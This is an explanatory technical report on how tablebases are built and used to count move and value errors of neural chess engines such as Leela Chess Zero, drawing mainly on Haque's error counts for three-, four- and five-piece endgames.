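# Endgame errors of neural chess networks measured against tablebases

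## Endgame tablebases and neural chess engines

An endgame tablebase is a computed database that gives the exact result of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. Free tablebases cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. A neural chess engine is a program that chooses moves using a trained neural network. The best known are AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0 for short), an open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method for chess.

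Both engines play far better than any human, but nobody has solved chess from the starting position, so for most positions there is no exact answer to check their judgments against. For small endgames, the tablebase gives the position's theoretical value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. An engine that turns a won position into a draw has therefore made a demonstrable mistake. Haque (2021) used tablebases this way in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, to examine how far an AlphaZero-style engine is from perfect play.

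### Working backwards from checkmate

A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and in checkmate when no legal move gets it out of check. Checkmate ends the game. If the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, the position is stalemate, which is a draw. Tablebase programs work backward from checkmate positions, a method called retrograde analysis.

For the endgame in which White has a king and rook against Black's king, the program first lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Then it marks the checkmates. In one, the White king is on b6, the rook on h8 and the Black king on b8. The rook attacks the whole back rank and the White king covers a7, b7 and c7, so the Black king cannot escape. This position is a loss for Black in 0 plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

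Now the program takes back a White move. With the rook on h1 instead of h8 and White to move, White can mate at once by playing the rook to h8. One such move is enough, so the program marks the position as a win in 1 ply. Taking back a Black move requires a stricter test, because every Black move must lose. With White's pieces still on b6 and h1, the Black king on a8 and Black to move, Black's only legal move is to b8, which allows the mate just described. The position is therefore a loss in 2 plies. If Black had a second move whose result was still open, the program would have to leave the position unmarked and return to it in a later round. One more step back, the White king is on c6 with White to move. White has no mate in one, but the king can move to b6 and reach the position that Black loses in 2 plies, so this is a win in 3 plies.

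The whole construction consists of repeating these two tests:

- A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

The program alternates between these two steps, moving one ply further from mate each time, until a round marks no new positions. With king and rook against king, the process ends quickly because White, when it is White's turn, never needs more than sixteen moves to mate. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. In this endgame, every draw is either a position in which Black can immediately take an undefended rook or a stalemate, such as White king a6, White rook b1, Black king a8 with Black to move.

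A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so a program needs the smaller tables before it can finish the larger one. Pawns add a second dependency, because a pawn that reaches the last rank becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, which produces a different ending with the same number of pieces. Programs therefore compute pawnless endings first, then those with one pawn, then those with two. According to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess about its eight-piece tables, solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly requires 175 other eight-piece endings. Allowing promotion only to a queen would cut this to 8, but would give the wrong result in some positions, because occasionally the only good move is to promote to a lesser piece.

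### What the tables record

Chess programmers name an ending by its pieces. Here, capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's: K is the king, Q the queen, R the rook, B the bishop, N the knight and P the pawn. KRk is the ending above, and KQkr is king and queen against king and rook. (Many sources write the latter as KQvKR.) KRkq needs no separate table because swapping the colours turns it into KQkr. Counted this way, there are 5 endings with three pieces and 30 with four. In half of the 30, one side has only its king, and in the rest each side has one piece besides its king. Programs also store mirror images of a position only once.

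The simplest information a tablebase can record about a position is whether it is a win, draw or loss (WDL) for the player to move. WDL alone is not always enough to win a won game, because a player could move from one winning position to another forever without making progress. To avoid this, the player also needs a distance, such as the number of moves to mate.

DTM, the distance to mate, is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. The KRk position with the White king on c6 has a DTM of 3, which chess players call mate in two. DTZ, the distance to zeroing, is the number of plies to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, or to mate if mate comes first. Captures and pawn moves reset the counter of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without either.

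In KRk, DTZ and DTM are equal because White has no pawn to push and nothing to capture. In KQkr they usually differ, because White normally has to win the rook before giving mate. DTZ counts only to the capture, while DTM also counts the KQk ending that follows. A position can have a small DTZ and a large DTM, for instance when a harmless pawn move is available immediately but mate is still forty moves away. Play by DTZ therefore pushes pawns at the first opportunity, which, as Lichess remarks, does not always look natural to people. But it avoids running into the fifty-move rule wherever possible, which play by DTM does not guarantee. A third metric, distance to conversion (DTC), counts to the next winning capture or promotion and ignores ordinary pawn moves.

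The two collections that matter most for work on neural engines are Gaviota and Syzygy. Gaviota stores DTM and stops at five pieces. Syzygy, by the Dutch programmer Ronald de Man, stores WDL and DTZ in two separate files for each ending. This split suits engines because, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, they consult the WDL file very often to decide which endings to aim for, and need the DTZ file only to play out the ending once it is on the board. Anyone who wants both the result of a position and its distance from mate has to combine the collections, as Haque did by taking DTZ from Syzygy and DTM from Gaviota.

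### Seven pieces, and part of eight

The seven-piece Syzygy set has been complete since 2018. Bojun Guo computed it in five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The set covers 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal positions. revoof puts its size at 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. The set is this small because neighbouring positions in a table tend to have the same result, and long runs of equal entries compress well. An older seven-piece set, Lomonosov, is proprietary and takes up about 100 terabytes.

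Chess has about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, some ninety times as many as with seven, spread over 2,520 endings. In Koistinen and syzygy (2026), *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a forum thread from May and June 2026, de Man (who posts as "syzygy") discusses a new generator that keeps most of its working data compressed on disk. It has already produced some pawnless eight-piece tables, such as five knights against a queen. Urban Koistinen estimated that 150 large hard disks would be enough to generate all the eight-piece tables in about three years. That estimate assumes five hours per table, which de Man called far too optimistic. He expects the work to take many decades on a single machine like his own, since the 792 endings with exactly one pawn would alone take over sixty years at a month each. Hosting the finished files would then require around two petabytes of storage.

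Only part of the eight-piece tablebase is public, and Lichess describes the full set as not on the horizon. Marc Bourzutschky and Lichess have released 63 tebibytes of tables for eight-piece positions in which at least one White pawn and one Black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless a capture happens first, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose result is already in the tables. This removes most of the dependencies that make the full set so hard to compute. The released tables cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but Lichess finds that they cover about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games, presumably because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and one often survives.

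### The two heads and how self-play trains them

An AlphaZero-style engine has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes the board as input, usually along with the last few positions of the game, and has two outputs that share most of the computation. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. The value head estimates the result of the position. In AlphaZero, this estimate is a single number v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw.

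AlphaZero started with random weights and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It then played against itself in enormous numbers of games, picking each move with the search that the next subsection describes. For every position in these games the program stored two targets. One is π, the share of the search effort that went to each move. The other is z, the final result of the game: +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following quantity small:

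(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the game's result. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities p match the search's move probabilities π. The third, with a small constant λ, keeps the weights from growing large. Since the search guided by the network is stronger than the network alone, training the policy head to match π improves the network, which then makes the search stronger.

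In endgames, the game result z need not equal the theoretical value, because it comes from a game between two copies of an imperfect player. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the value head learns the average result of positions that the network represents similarly. If the defending copy errs and loses six games out of ten in some family of drawn endings, and draws the other four, the training data push v towards +0.6 for the stronger side. Nothing in the loss function corrects this until the defence improves. The policy head is also trained to match the search output, whether or not the move chosen by search keeps the theoretical value.

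### Search by averages

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, follows moves down from the root until it reaches a new position, which the engine adds to the tree and evaluates once with the network. The policy head gives a probability for each move from that position, and the value head estimates the position's value. The engine passes this estimate back up to the root, updating the running average of each move along the path. The estimate changes sign at every ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Earlier versions of MCTS estimated a new position's value by playing random games to the end, but AlphaZero uses the value head instead. If the new position is checkmate or a draw by rule, the engine uses the true result rather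 than an estimate. It can do the same when a tablebase covers the position, by looking up the result, which chess programmers call probing.

At every position s on the way down, the simulation follows the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of all simulations that have gone through the move, and N(s,a) is the number of those simulations. P(s,a) is the move's probability from the policy head, and ΣN is the total of N over all legal moves in the position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term; in practice engines increase it slowly as the search gets longer. The rule is called PUCT, for "predictor" plus UCT, an older formula.

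A numerical example shows how the two terms can favour different moves. Suppose c = 2 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The policy head's top move has P = 0.6, 80 simulations and an average of 0.10. Its second term is 2 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.15, so its total is just under 0.25. Another move has P = 0.05, 4 simulations and an average of 0.05. Its second term is 2 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.20, so its total is 0.25, slightly higher than the top move's, and it gets the next simulation. If that simulation returns −0.2, the move's average falls to 0, its total drops to about 0.17 and the search goes back to the top move. If it returns +1, the average rises to 0.24, the total rises to about 0.41 and the search continues down this branch.

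When the search budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most simulations. A good move may not get enough simulations if the policy head gave it a very low probability. Because Q is an average, a decisive result found deep in the tree has to outweigh the mistaken estimates already included, unless the engine has a separate way to pass proven results up the tree.

An engine can also play without search, choosing either the policy head's top move or the legal move that the value head rates highest. Leela has offered both as built-in options since *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*, released in 2025, but tree search remains the default. That release also includes an experimental search that merges identical positions reached by different move orders. In this report, searchless models are networks that pick moves from their own outputs.

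### From AlphaZero to BT4

Gary Linscott, a co-author of the engine Stockfish, announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018 as an adaptation of the Go program Leela Zero. Volunteers' computers play Leela's training games and upload them to a central server, whereas DeepMind had the hardware to generate its own. The project began as a reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaZero, but its outputs and network design now differ from the original.

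Leela's most important change from AlphaZero for endgames is in the value head. AlphaZero's value head outputs a single number, which is 0 both for a dead draw and for a position in which each side wins half the time. Leela's newer networks output separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss, which correspond to the three results that a WDL table stores. The search can recover a single number by subtracting the loss probability from the win probability. Leela also has an output that predicts how many plies remain in the game, which Haque lists among the features that AlphaZero lacked.

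Early Leela networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. A convolutional network processes the board as an image and, in each layer, combines every square with its immediate neighbours. Information about a rook on h1 therefore takes several layers to reach h8. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists the first network sizes, from 6 blocks of layers with 64 filters each to 20 blocks with 256. The project numbers its training runs. T60 replaced T40 in 2019, and T80 came later. A contributor called jhorthos trained "J" networks of other sizes on the same games as these self-play "T" networks, and the "J" networks often did better in tournaments. According to Haque, Leela overtook AlphaZero's published playing strength in 2020.

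Chess engines began switching to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in 2022. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every square draw on every other square within a single layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 release v0.29.0* (2022) first added attention to the policy head, and full transformer networks followed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting design, which treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and adds a learned adjustment that depends on the position, so that attention can follow the lines along which pieces move. The transformer was tested inside the full engine against a convolutional network of nearly the same size (191 million parameters against 195 million), in 2,000 games at three time controls, and was more than 100 Elo points stronger at each. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

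Monroe and colleagues trained on existing self-play games from Leela. They report that the strength of the player that produced the games, including its search, mattered, but that it made almost no difference whether the player used a convolutional network or a transformer. The leading transformer networks from Leela's own community were trained in a similar way. For example, Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* describes BT4-spsa-1740 as a contributor's network trained on games from the T80 run.

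BT4 is still Leela Chess Zero's main network in late 2026. It has 15 layers of width 1,024 and was already playing in 2024, when Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) to Stockfish by 43 points to 57. In early 2026, the project's list *Best Networks* put a refined version, BT4-it332, first, as the network the project sends to competitions. The smaller BT3, T82, T3 and T1 remain in use on weaker hardware. According to the project's FAQ, BT4's successor, BT5, is slower and plays worse even when both search the same number of positions. Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*, relayed the developers' report from April that further self-play training of BT4 had only brought it back to its earlier strength, and that interruptions had hampered training since January. As far as the project's public record shows, no announced network has replaced BT4 since. Leela came third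 in TCEC's 2026 Premier Division, behind Stockfish and the newcomer Reckless, and missed the final, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*.

Measurements from 2021, such as Haque's, cover convolutional networks that the project has since retired from top competition. The error rates cannot be assumed to apply to BT4 without a new test.

Stockfish, the usual point of comparison, uses alpha-beta search, which takes the value of the line with best play by both sides instead of averaging, and skips branches that cannot change the outcome. It has no policy head, and it examines vastly more positions with a much smaller network. The two engines' evaluations are not independent, however, because the current version, Stockfish 19, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network.

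## When a network's evaluation counts as wrong

Tablebases can expose two faults in a neural engine. A move error is a move that turns a theoretical win into a draw or loss, or a theoretical draw into a loss. A value error is a gap between the value head's estimate and the position's theoretical value, whatever move the engine plays.

The two can differ, as one of Haque's positions shows. White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and it is Black's turn. A queen check from g1 wins, while one from a1 only draws. Leela's policy head gave the drawing check a probability of 10.7% and the winning check 9.7%, so its top choice was a move error. The value head rated the position at 0.35 after the winning check and 0.01 after the drawing check. Choosing the check with the higher value would have found the win, even though 0.35 is far below the theoretical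 value of +1.

### Counting move errors

Haque's way of counting move errors was used earlier to study human players. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) wanted a large set of human decisions in which mistakes could be identified with certainty. They used six-piece tablebases and counted a blunder whenever a move worsened the theoretical value. They chose not to use a chess engine because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and it is then hard to call the lower-rated move a mistake. They collected 24.6 million decisions in positions that were not already lost from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server, and another 880,000 from about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players.

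Haque applied the same definition to Leela, so any move that keeps a win counts as correct, even if it makes the win longer.

### Expected result and theoretical value

Value errors are harder to interpret because the value head's training target is the result of self-play games, not the theoretical value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines AlphaZero's value as v ≈ E[z|s], the expected final result z of a game from position s. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* uses the same definition.

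The theoretical value v\* and the expected result V combine the available moves differently:

v\*(s) = max v\*(s,m)

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s,m)

Here v\*(s,m) and V(s,m) are the values after move m for the player who makes it, and π(m) is the probability that the engine plays m. Suppose a position has one winning move, and the engine plays it 70% of the time and a drawing move otherwise. The theoretical value is 1, but the expected result is 0.7, even if neither side makes another error.

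Leela's developers treat its win, draw and loss probabilities (W, D and L) as forecasts about particular players. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes settings that adjust these probabilities to the players' ratings, with a rule of thumb that each doubling of thinking time is worth 50 rating points. Less accurate players get a wider spread of results, whereas a theoretical value would be the same for all players. The developers also had to correct for blunders that training deliberately induces in self-play games, because these would otherwise distort the recorded results.

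*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested whether a Leela value head behaves like the second equation. The test used 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final policy output did not. The value head's average win probability in these positions was 21.6%. Averaging its estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, gave 23.0%. The solution accounted for more than half of that figure, although the policy head gave it only 16.9% of the probability. The value head's average win probability after the solution was 75.6%, so an estimate based on the best move alone would have been far higher.

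This agreement between the two heads does not make 21.6% a good forecast of self-play, which chooses its moves by search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution. Self-play from these positions would probably have produced wins much more often than the value head estimated. A value error can therefore have two parts:

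v − v\* = (v − E[z]) + (E[z] − v\*)

The first bracket is the head's error in predicting self-play results. The second comes from imperfect play and would remain even if the head fitted its training data perfectly. A tablebase supplies only v\*, so comparing the head's output with it gives only the sum of the two brackets. Separating them would require many self-play games from the same position.

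### A draw that White often wins

In a hypothetical tablebase draw, White has extra material and wins 40% of self-play games from the position, draws 60% and never loses. The network trains on these results without tablebase correction. A well-fitted value head then outputs W = 0.4, D = 0.6 and L = 0, so W−L is 0.4, while the theoretical value is 0. The whole value error of 0.4 comes from Black's imperfect defence.

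Training would penalise the head for giving the theoretical value instead. Measured against the game results, the average squared error of an output of 0.4 is

0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

while an output of 0 has an average squared error of 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

Whether 0.4 counts as wrong depends on the scoring rule. One rule takes the most probable of W, D and L as the network's predicted result. Another uses the expected score, W + D/2, and counts anything within a band around 0.5 as a draw. Squared error measures how far W−L is from the theoretical value, without classifying the output as a win, draw or loss. The table applies all three to the example and to two other hypothetical outputs for the same drawn position, with a draw band of 0.45 to 0.55.

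| W / D / L | W−L | Most probable result | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 / 0.60 / 0 | 0.40 | Draw (right) | 0.70, win (wrong) | 0.16 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 / 0 | 0.55 | Win (wrong) | 0.775, win (wrong) | 0.30 |
| 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.34 | 0.02 | Win (wrong) | 0.51, draw (right) | 0.0004 |

The third output has almost no squared error only because its large win and loss probabilities cancel. It gives a draw less probability than the other two outputs do. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) includes a similar real output, a sample from the opening with W = 0.395, D = 0.324 and L = 0.281. The most-probable rule counts this as a win for White, although W−L is only 0.114.

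The choice of thresholds is also arbitrary. Widening the band for draws to between 0.25 and 0.75 would change the first output in the table from wrong to right. At the opposite extreme, Shawul (2018), in the forum thread *Are draws hard to predict?*, described a single-output network for which 0.51 counted as a win and 0.49 as a loss. With no band for draws, almost every drawn game lowers the measured accuracy.

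Calibration applies to groups of positions. A head is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the positions to which it gives a 40% chance of a win turn out to be wins. In the hypothetical draw, the head is calibrated against game results, but it is badly calibrated against a tablebase if all the positions with this output are draws.

The same output can arise without imperfect play. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 1,000 positions, of which 400 are theoretical wins and 600 are draws, and self-play always reaches the correct result. A well-fitted head again outputs 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for each. It is now calibrated against both the games and the tablebase, yet the most-probable rule counts all 400 wins as errors. These errors arise because the network cannot tell the positions apart, not because of faulty defence as in the first example.

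Published accuracy figures need the same care. Monroe and colleagues report a value accuracy of 89.0% for a small transformer trained on Leela's self-play games, but this measures agreement with game results, which they note cannot reach 100% because self-play is partly random. In the hypothetical draw, no head could score above 60%. A model of similar size and design that they trained on human games reached only 62.8%, probably in large part because human results are harder to predict.

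### Why move errors do not reveal an overrated draw

Suppose the value head rated the hypothetical draw at 0.95 instead of 0.4. White would keep trying to win until the game ended by repetition or the fifty-move rule. White could do this without making a move error, because a move from a drawn position is an error only if it loses.

In some endings the stronger side cannot lose. With king and rook against king and bishop (KRkb), Black has no winning positions, because a king and bishop cannot force mate even after winning the rook. White's error rate in drawn KRkb positions is therefore zero for any player, even one that moves at random.

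In endings like this, move errors in drawn positions measure whether the defender avoids losing. Testing whether a network rates draws as wins requires comparing its value head directly with the tablebase, and Haque left that comparison for future work.

In a won position, the engine may play a drawing move instead of a winning one if the value head rates the drawn position higher. This error alone does not show whether the value head rated the draw too high or the win too low.

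Some value errors are arguably not defects. Anderson and colleagues discuss "speculative play", in which a player chooses whichever of two drawing moves the opponent is more likely to answer badly. The theoretical value is 0 after either move, so it cannot guide this choice, but an accurate estimate of the expected result can if the opponent makes the same kinds of mistakes as the self-play defender.

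### Which positions enter the count

The choice of positions can change an error rate more than a large difference in skill. Anderson and colleagues define a position's blunder potential β as the number of legal moves that are blunders divided by the number of all legal moves. They fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The predicted blunder rate is then

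β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was about c = 15 for the amateurs and c = 100 for the tournament players. With c = 100, the blunder rate is 0.4% at β = 0.3 and 8.3% at β = 0.9. With c = 15, it is 2.8% at β = 0.3, so an amateur in these positions blunders much less often than a tournament player in the more dangerous positions at β = 0.9. In the recorded games, too, players rated 2700 blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3.

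Anderson and colleagues took their positions from real games, so common positions, some of which recurred thousands of times, carried more weight. Haque generated every unique legal position in the smaller endings and counted each one once. This covers each ending completely, but it includes many positions that sensible play would rarely produce, such as those where an undefended piece can be captured.

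In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller examined winning positions with king and rook against king and pawn. The pawn was under attack in about 29% of them. Their figures imply that Leela's policy head erred in roughly 0.14% of the positions where the pawn was attacked and 1.6% of the others. A sample with a smaller share of attacked pawns would therefore give the same network a higher error rate.

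The error rate also depends on which positions are counted. Anderson and colleagues excluded positions in which no blunder is possible, including all lost positions. Haque kept only positions whose legal moves lead to at least two different results, which has the same effect. In a sample of king, queen and rook against king and queen, Haque's filter removed 383,449 of 1,214,165 legal positions. Keeping them would have lowered the error rate by almost a third.

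Sadmine and colleagues left out lost positions but kept draws in which no move can be an error. They report that Stockfish and Leela both made no errors in 106,040 positions with a king and a single bishop or knight against a bare king. Every such position is a draw whatever either side plays, so the absence of errors isn't evidence of skill. Haque omitted both endings for this reason. Sadmine and colleagues do report wins and draws separately, so these positions don't affect the error rates for wins.

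The side to move has a similar effect. If a network makes 25 errors in 1,000 drawn KRkb positions, half with White to move and half with Black to move, all 25 must be Black's. The defender's error rate is then 5%, but the combined rate is 2.5%. Tests of value errors must also track the side to move, since an output of +0.4 favours White when White is to move and Black when Black is to move.

### The half-move clock and missing history

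Leela's input includes the pieces on the board and the half-move clock, which counts plies toward the fifty-move rule. Sadmine and colleagues set this clock to zero in every position, which gives the winning side the full fifty moves. In a real game, some of those moves may already have been used, which can turn a long win into a draw. The value head may also give a different estimate for the same pieces when the clock stands at 60, and a test with every clock at zero does not measure this. Anderson and colleagues ignored the fifty-move rule and draws by repetition, judging that they made almost no difference to the human data.

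Missing past positions are a further problem. Sandmann and colleagues describe Leela's input as 112 layers of 64 squares each. The current position and the seven before it take up 13 layers each, 12 for the pieces and one to mark a repetition. The remaining eight layers hold castling rights, the side to move, the clock and two constants. A tablebase position has no previous moves, so when a user enters one, Leela Chess Zero by default copies it into all seven empty places. The input then shows the same board in all eight positions, which is impossible in a game because every move changes the board. Self-play games lack history only in their first few moves, when nearly all the pieces are still present, so a network has little chance to learn what this input means in an endgame.

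Neither Haque nor Sadmine and colleagues report testing how much the missing game history changes the error rates. Sandmann and colleagues avoided the problem for their puzzles by downloading the original games and replaying them up to the puzzle position. In one experiment, they slightly altered the puzzle positions, so the history no longer matched. They repeated that experiment once with copied positions in place of the history and once with a version of the network that ignores history, and reached the same conclusions. This makes a very large effect less likely, but the positions were tactical puzzles from games rather than a complete set of endgames.

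Most tablebase positions have never occurred in a recorded game, so replaying games cannot supply a history for all of them. Instead, a network can be trained to handle missing history. Monroe and colleagues did this with their models of human play by hiding a random amount of the history in 5% of cases. This reduced the accuracy of move predictions by less than 0.05 percentage points.

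## Leela Chess Zero on complete three- and four-piece endgames

Haque made the most complete count so far of a Leela network's move errors, covering 20.7 million positions in nine small endings. The results appear in Haque's master's thesis and in a shorter 2021 conference paper with Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller. A strong 2021 network made an error in about one in 430 four-piece positions when it played the policy head's top move without search, and in about one in 230,000 with 1,600 simulations per move.

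### The positions

Haque tested three three-piece endgames, KQk, KRk and KPk, which are the only ones that contain both wins and draws. Of the four-piece endgames, Haque tested only those with two pieces on each side in which both sides have a reasonable number of won positions. The six that qualified were KQkq, KQkr, KRkr, KPkq, KPkr and KPkp.

The test covers every position in each ending it includes, but the conference paper overstates the selection by describing it as all the non-trivial endings of this size. The selection excludes every four-piece ending in which one side can draw but never win, such as KRkb, and some of those are hard to defend.

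For each ending, a program generated the legal positions, counting mirror images, rotations and colour-swapped copies as one. It then looked up the legal moves in the tablebases and stored which of them win, draw and lose. For KQkq, generating the positions took 3 hours of processor time and the lookups took about 36 hours. Only positions where different moves could lead to different results stayed in the test.

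Testing only one copy of each position does not show whether the network would choose the corresponding move in the mirror image. AlphaZero's training does not use symmetry in chess, so a network could find the right move with the queen on the left of the board and miss it with the queen on the right. Haque lists testing mirror images as future work.

### The two networks and the search settings

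Both networks come from Leela's T60 run. The strong one, number 608927, was the run's best network up to May 2021 and had a self-play rating of 3062. The weak one, number 600060, had a rating of 1717 after 60 updates from random weights. Self-play ratings come from games between Leela's own networks and are not on the same scale as human ratings.

Haque uses this pair to measure the effect of training, but the networks also differ in design. The strong one has 30 blocks of 384 filters, while the weak one has 24 blocks of 320 and lacks separate win, draw and loss outputs. These differences may explain some of the gap between them, but most of it is probably due to training, since the strong network had gone through almost 9,000 updates, judging by its number.

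Lc0 version 0.27 chose one move in each position, without playing the game out. It did this with the raw policy, meaning the policy head's top move, and again with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela uses 800 simulations per move in its training games.

Two settings differed from the defaults. Haque switched off "smart pruning", which stops giving simulations to unpromising moves early, because AlphaZero has no such feature. Haque also ran the search on a single processor thread, because with several threads Lc0 can choose different moves in the same position from one run to the next. This made the experiment slow, with KQkq alone taking 30 days.

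### Error counts by ending

The table gives the number of move errors in each setting.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, raw policy | Weak, 1,600 | Strong, raw policy | Strong, 400 | Strong, 800 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQk | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
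| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| All four-piece | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 79,991 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

The strong network's raw policy erred in 0.23% of the four-piece positions, but the rate varied from 0.010% in KRkr to 0.44% in KPkp. KPkp contained 23% of the positions and 44% of the errors. It also accounted for 52 of the 89 errors remaining at 1,600 simulations, and the other two endings with pawns accounted for 30 more. Pawn endings may be over-represented among the errors because their results often depend on a promotion many plies away.

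The weak network's error rates were similar across the six four-piece endings, ranging from 7.3% in KRkr to 11.7% in KPkr. Between the weak and the strong network, errors fell by a factor of about 700 in KRkr but only 23 in KPkp, leaving the strong network's error rates in these two endings 43-fold apart. More ways to go wrong in KPkp can't alone explain this gap, because the weak network's error rates would then have differed by much more. Rook endings may have come up more often in self-play, or the rules for playing KRkr correctly may be simpler for a network to represent, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

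Search also helped the strong network more. With 400 simulations, its four-piece errors fell by a factor of 67, compared with 12 for the weak network. The search relies on the policy and value heads, so errors in either can affect its choice of move. Even with 1,600 simulations, the weak network made more errors in total than the strong one did without search. It made fewer in KQkr, however, with 1,547 errors to the strong network's 4,011, and slightly fewer in KPkp.

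These error rates are per position, and winning a game takes many moves. In won KQkr positions, the strong network's raw policy erred 0.15% of the time. If each move in a 30-move win carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one error would be about 4.5%. This is a rough estimate because the positions along a winning line are not a random sample of the tablebase.

### Wins, draws and two faulty rows

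The conference paper also gives separate error rates for won and drawn positions. Haque and co-authors conclude that decisions are more accurate for draws in many of the endings. Two rows of that table do not match the error counts.

In the KPkq row, the raw policy's error rates are 0.00118% for wins and 0.00294% for draws. Those rates would produce about 60 errors, but the count is 6,132. The rates match the count if they are read as fractions rather than percentages, which would make them 0.118% and 0.294%. The rate for won positions at 1,600 simulations also has a misprint: "10.07" should be 1.07.

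The KPkr row cannot be corrected this way. Its raw-policy error rates are 0.202% for wins and 0.00122% for draws, but 13,227 errors in 5,514,997 positions gives a combined rate of 0.240%, which cannot be higher than both. The row also shows the error rate for wins doubling with 400 simulations, although the total number of errors fell from 13,227 to 196. The thesis repeats both rows as logarithms, so it cannot be used to correct them. The counts are the same in both works, and the thesis's averages by number of pieces follow from them.

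That leaves five four-piece endings to compare, after correcting KPkq:

| Ending | Raw-policy errors in won positions | Raw-policy errors in drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 0.296% | 0.027% |
| KRkr | 0.023% | 0.004% |
| KPkp | 0.439% | 0.445% |
| KPkq | 0.118% | 0.294% |
| KQkr | 0.153% | 2.01% |

Wins were harder in two endings, draws were harder in two, and KPkp was about level. These figures do not support a general rule that draws are easier, at least for the raw policy. The rates and counts imply that in KQkr, the most lopsided case, drawn positions were only about 5% of those tested but produced about 43% of the errors.

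The split also qualifies the claim that deeper search consistently helps. Deeper search reduces the total number of errors in every four-piece ending that still has errors at 400 simulations. In drawn KQkq positions, however, the rates correspond to 6 errors at 400 simulations, 9 at 800 and 6 at 1,600. Doubling the search can therefore add errors in part of an ending, although the numbers here are tiny.

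### From three pieces to five

Haque extended the test to one five-piece ending, KQRkq. Looking up all of its positions would have taken about 82 days of processor time, so Haque drew a random 1% sample. After the usual filter, the sample contained 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws.

The error rates of the strong network rise steeply with the number of pieces:

| Search | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (KQRkq sample) |
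|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 simulations | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 simulations | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 simulations | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Sampling adds little uncertainty, since about 15,400 errors in 830,716 positions give the raw-policy error rate a margin of only about 0.03 percentage points. The choice of ending matters far more. The eightfold rise from four pieces to five compares the average of six endings with one hard ending, KQRkq, and error rates among those six differ by a factor of 43. Haque picked KQRkq partly because its wins can be very long, so that it would include positions difficult for people.

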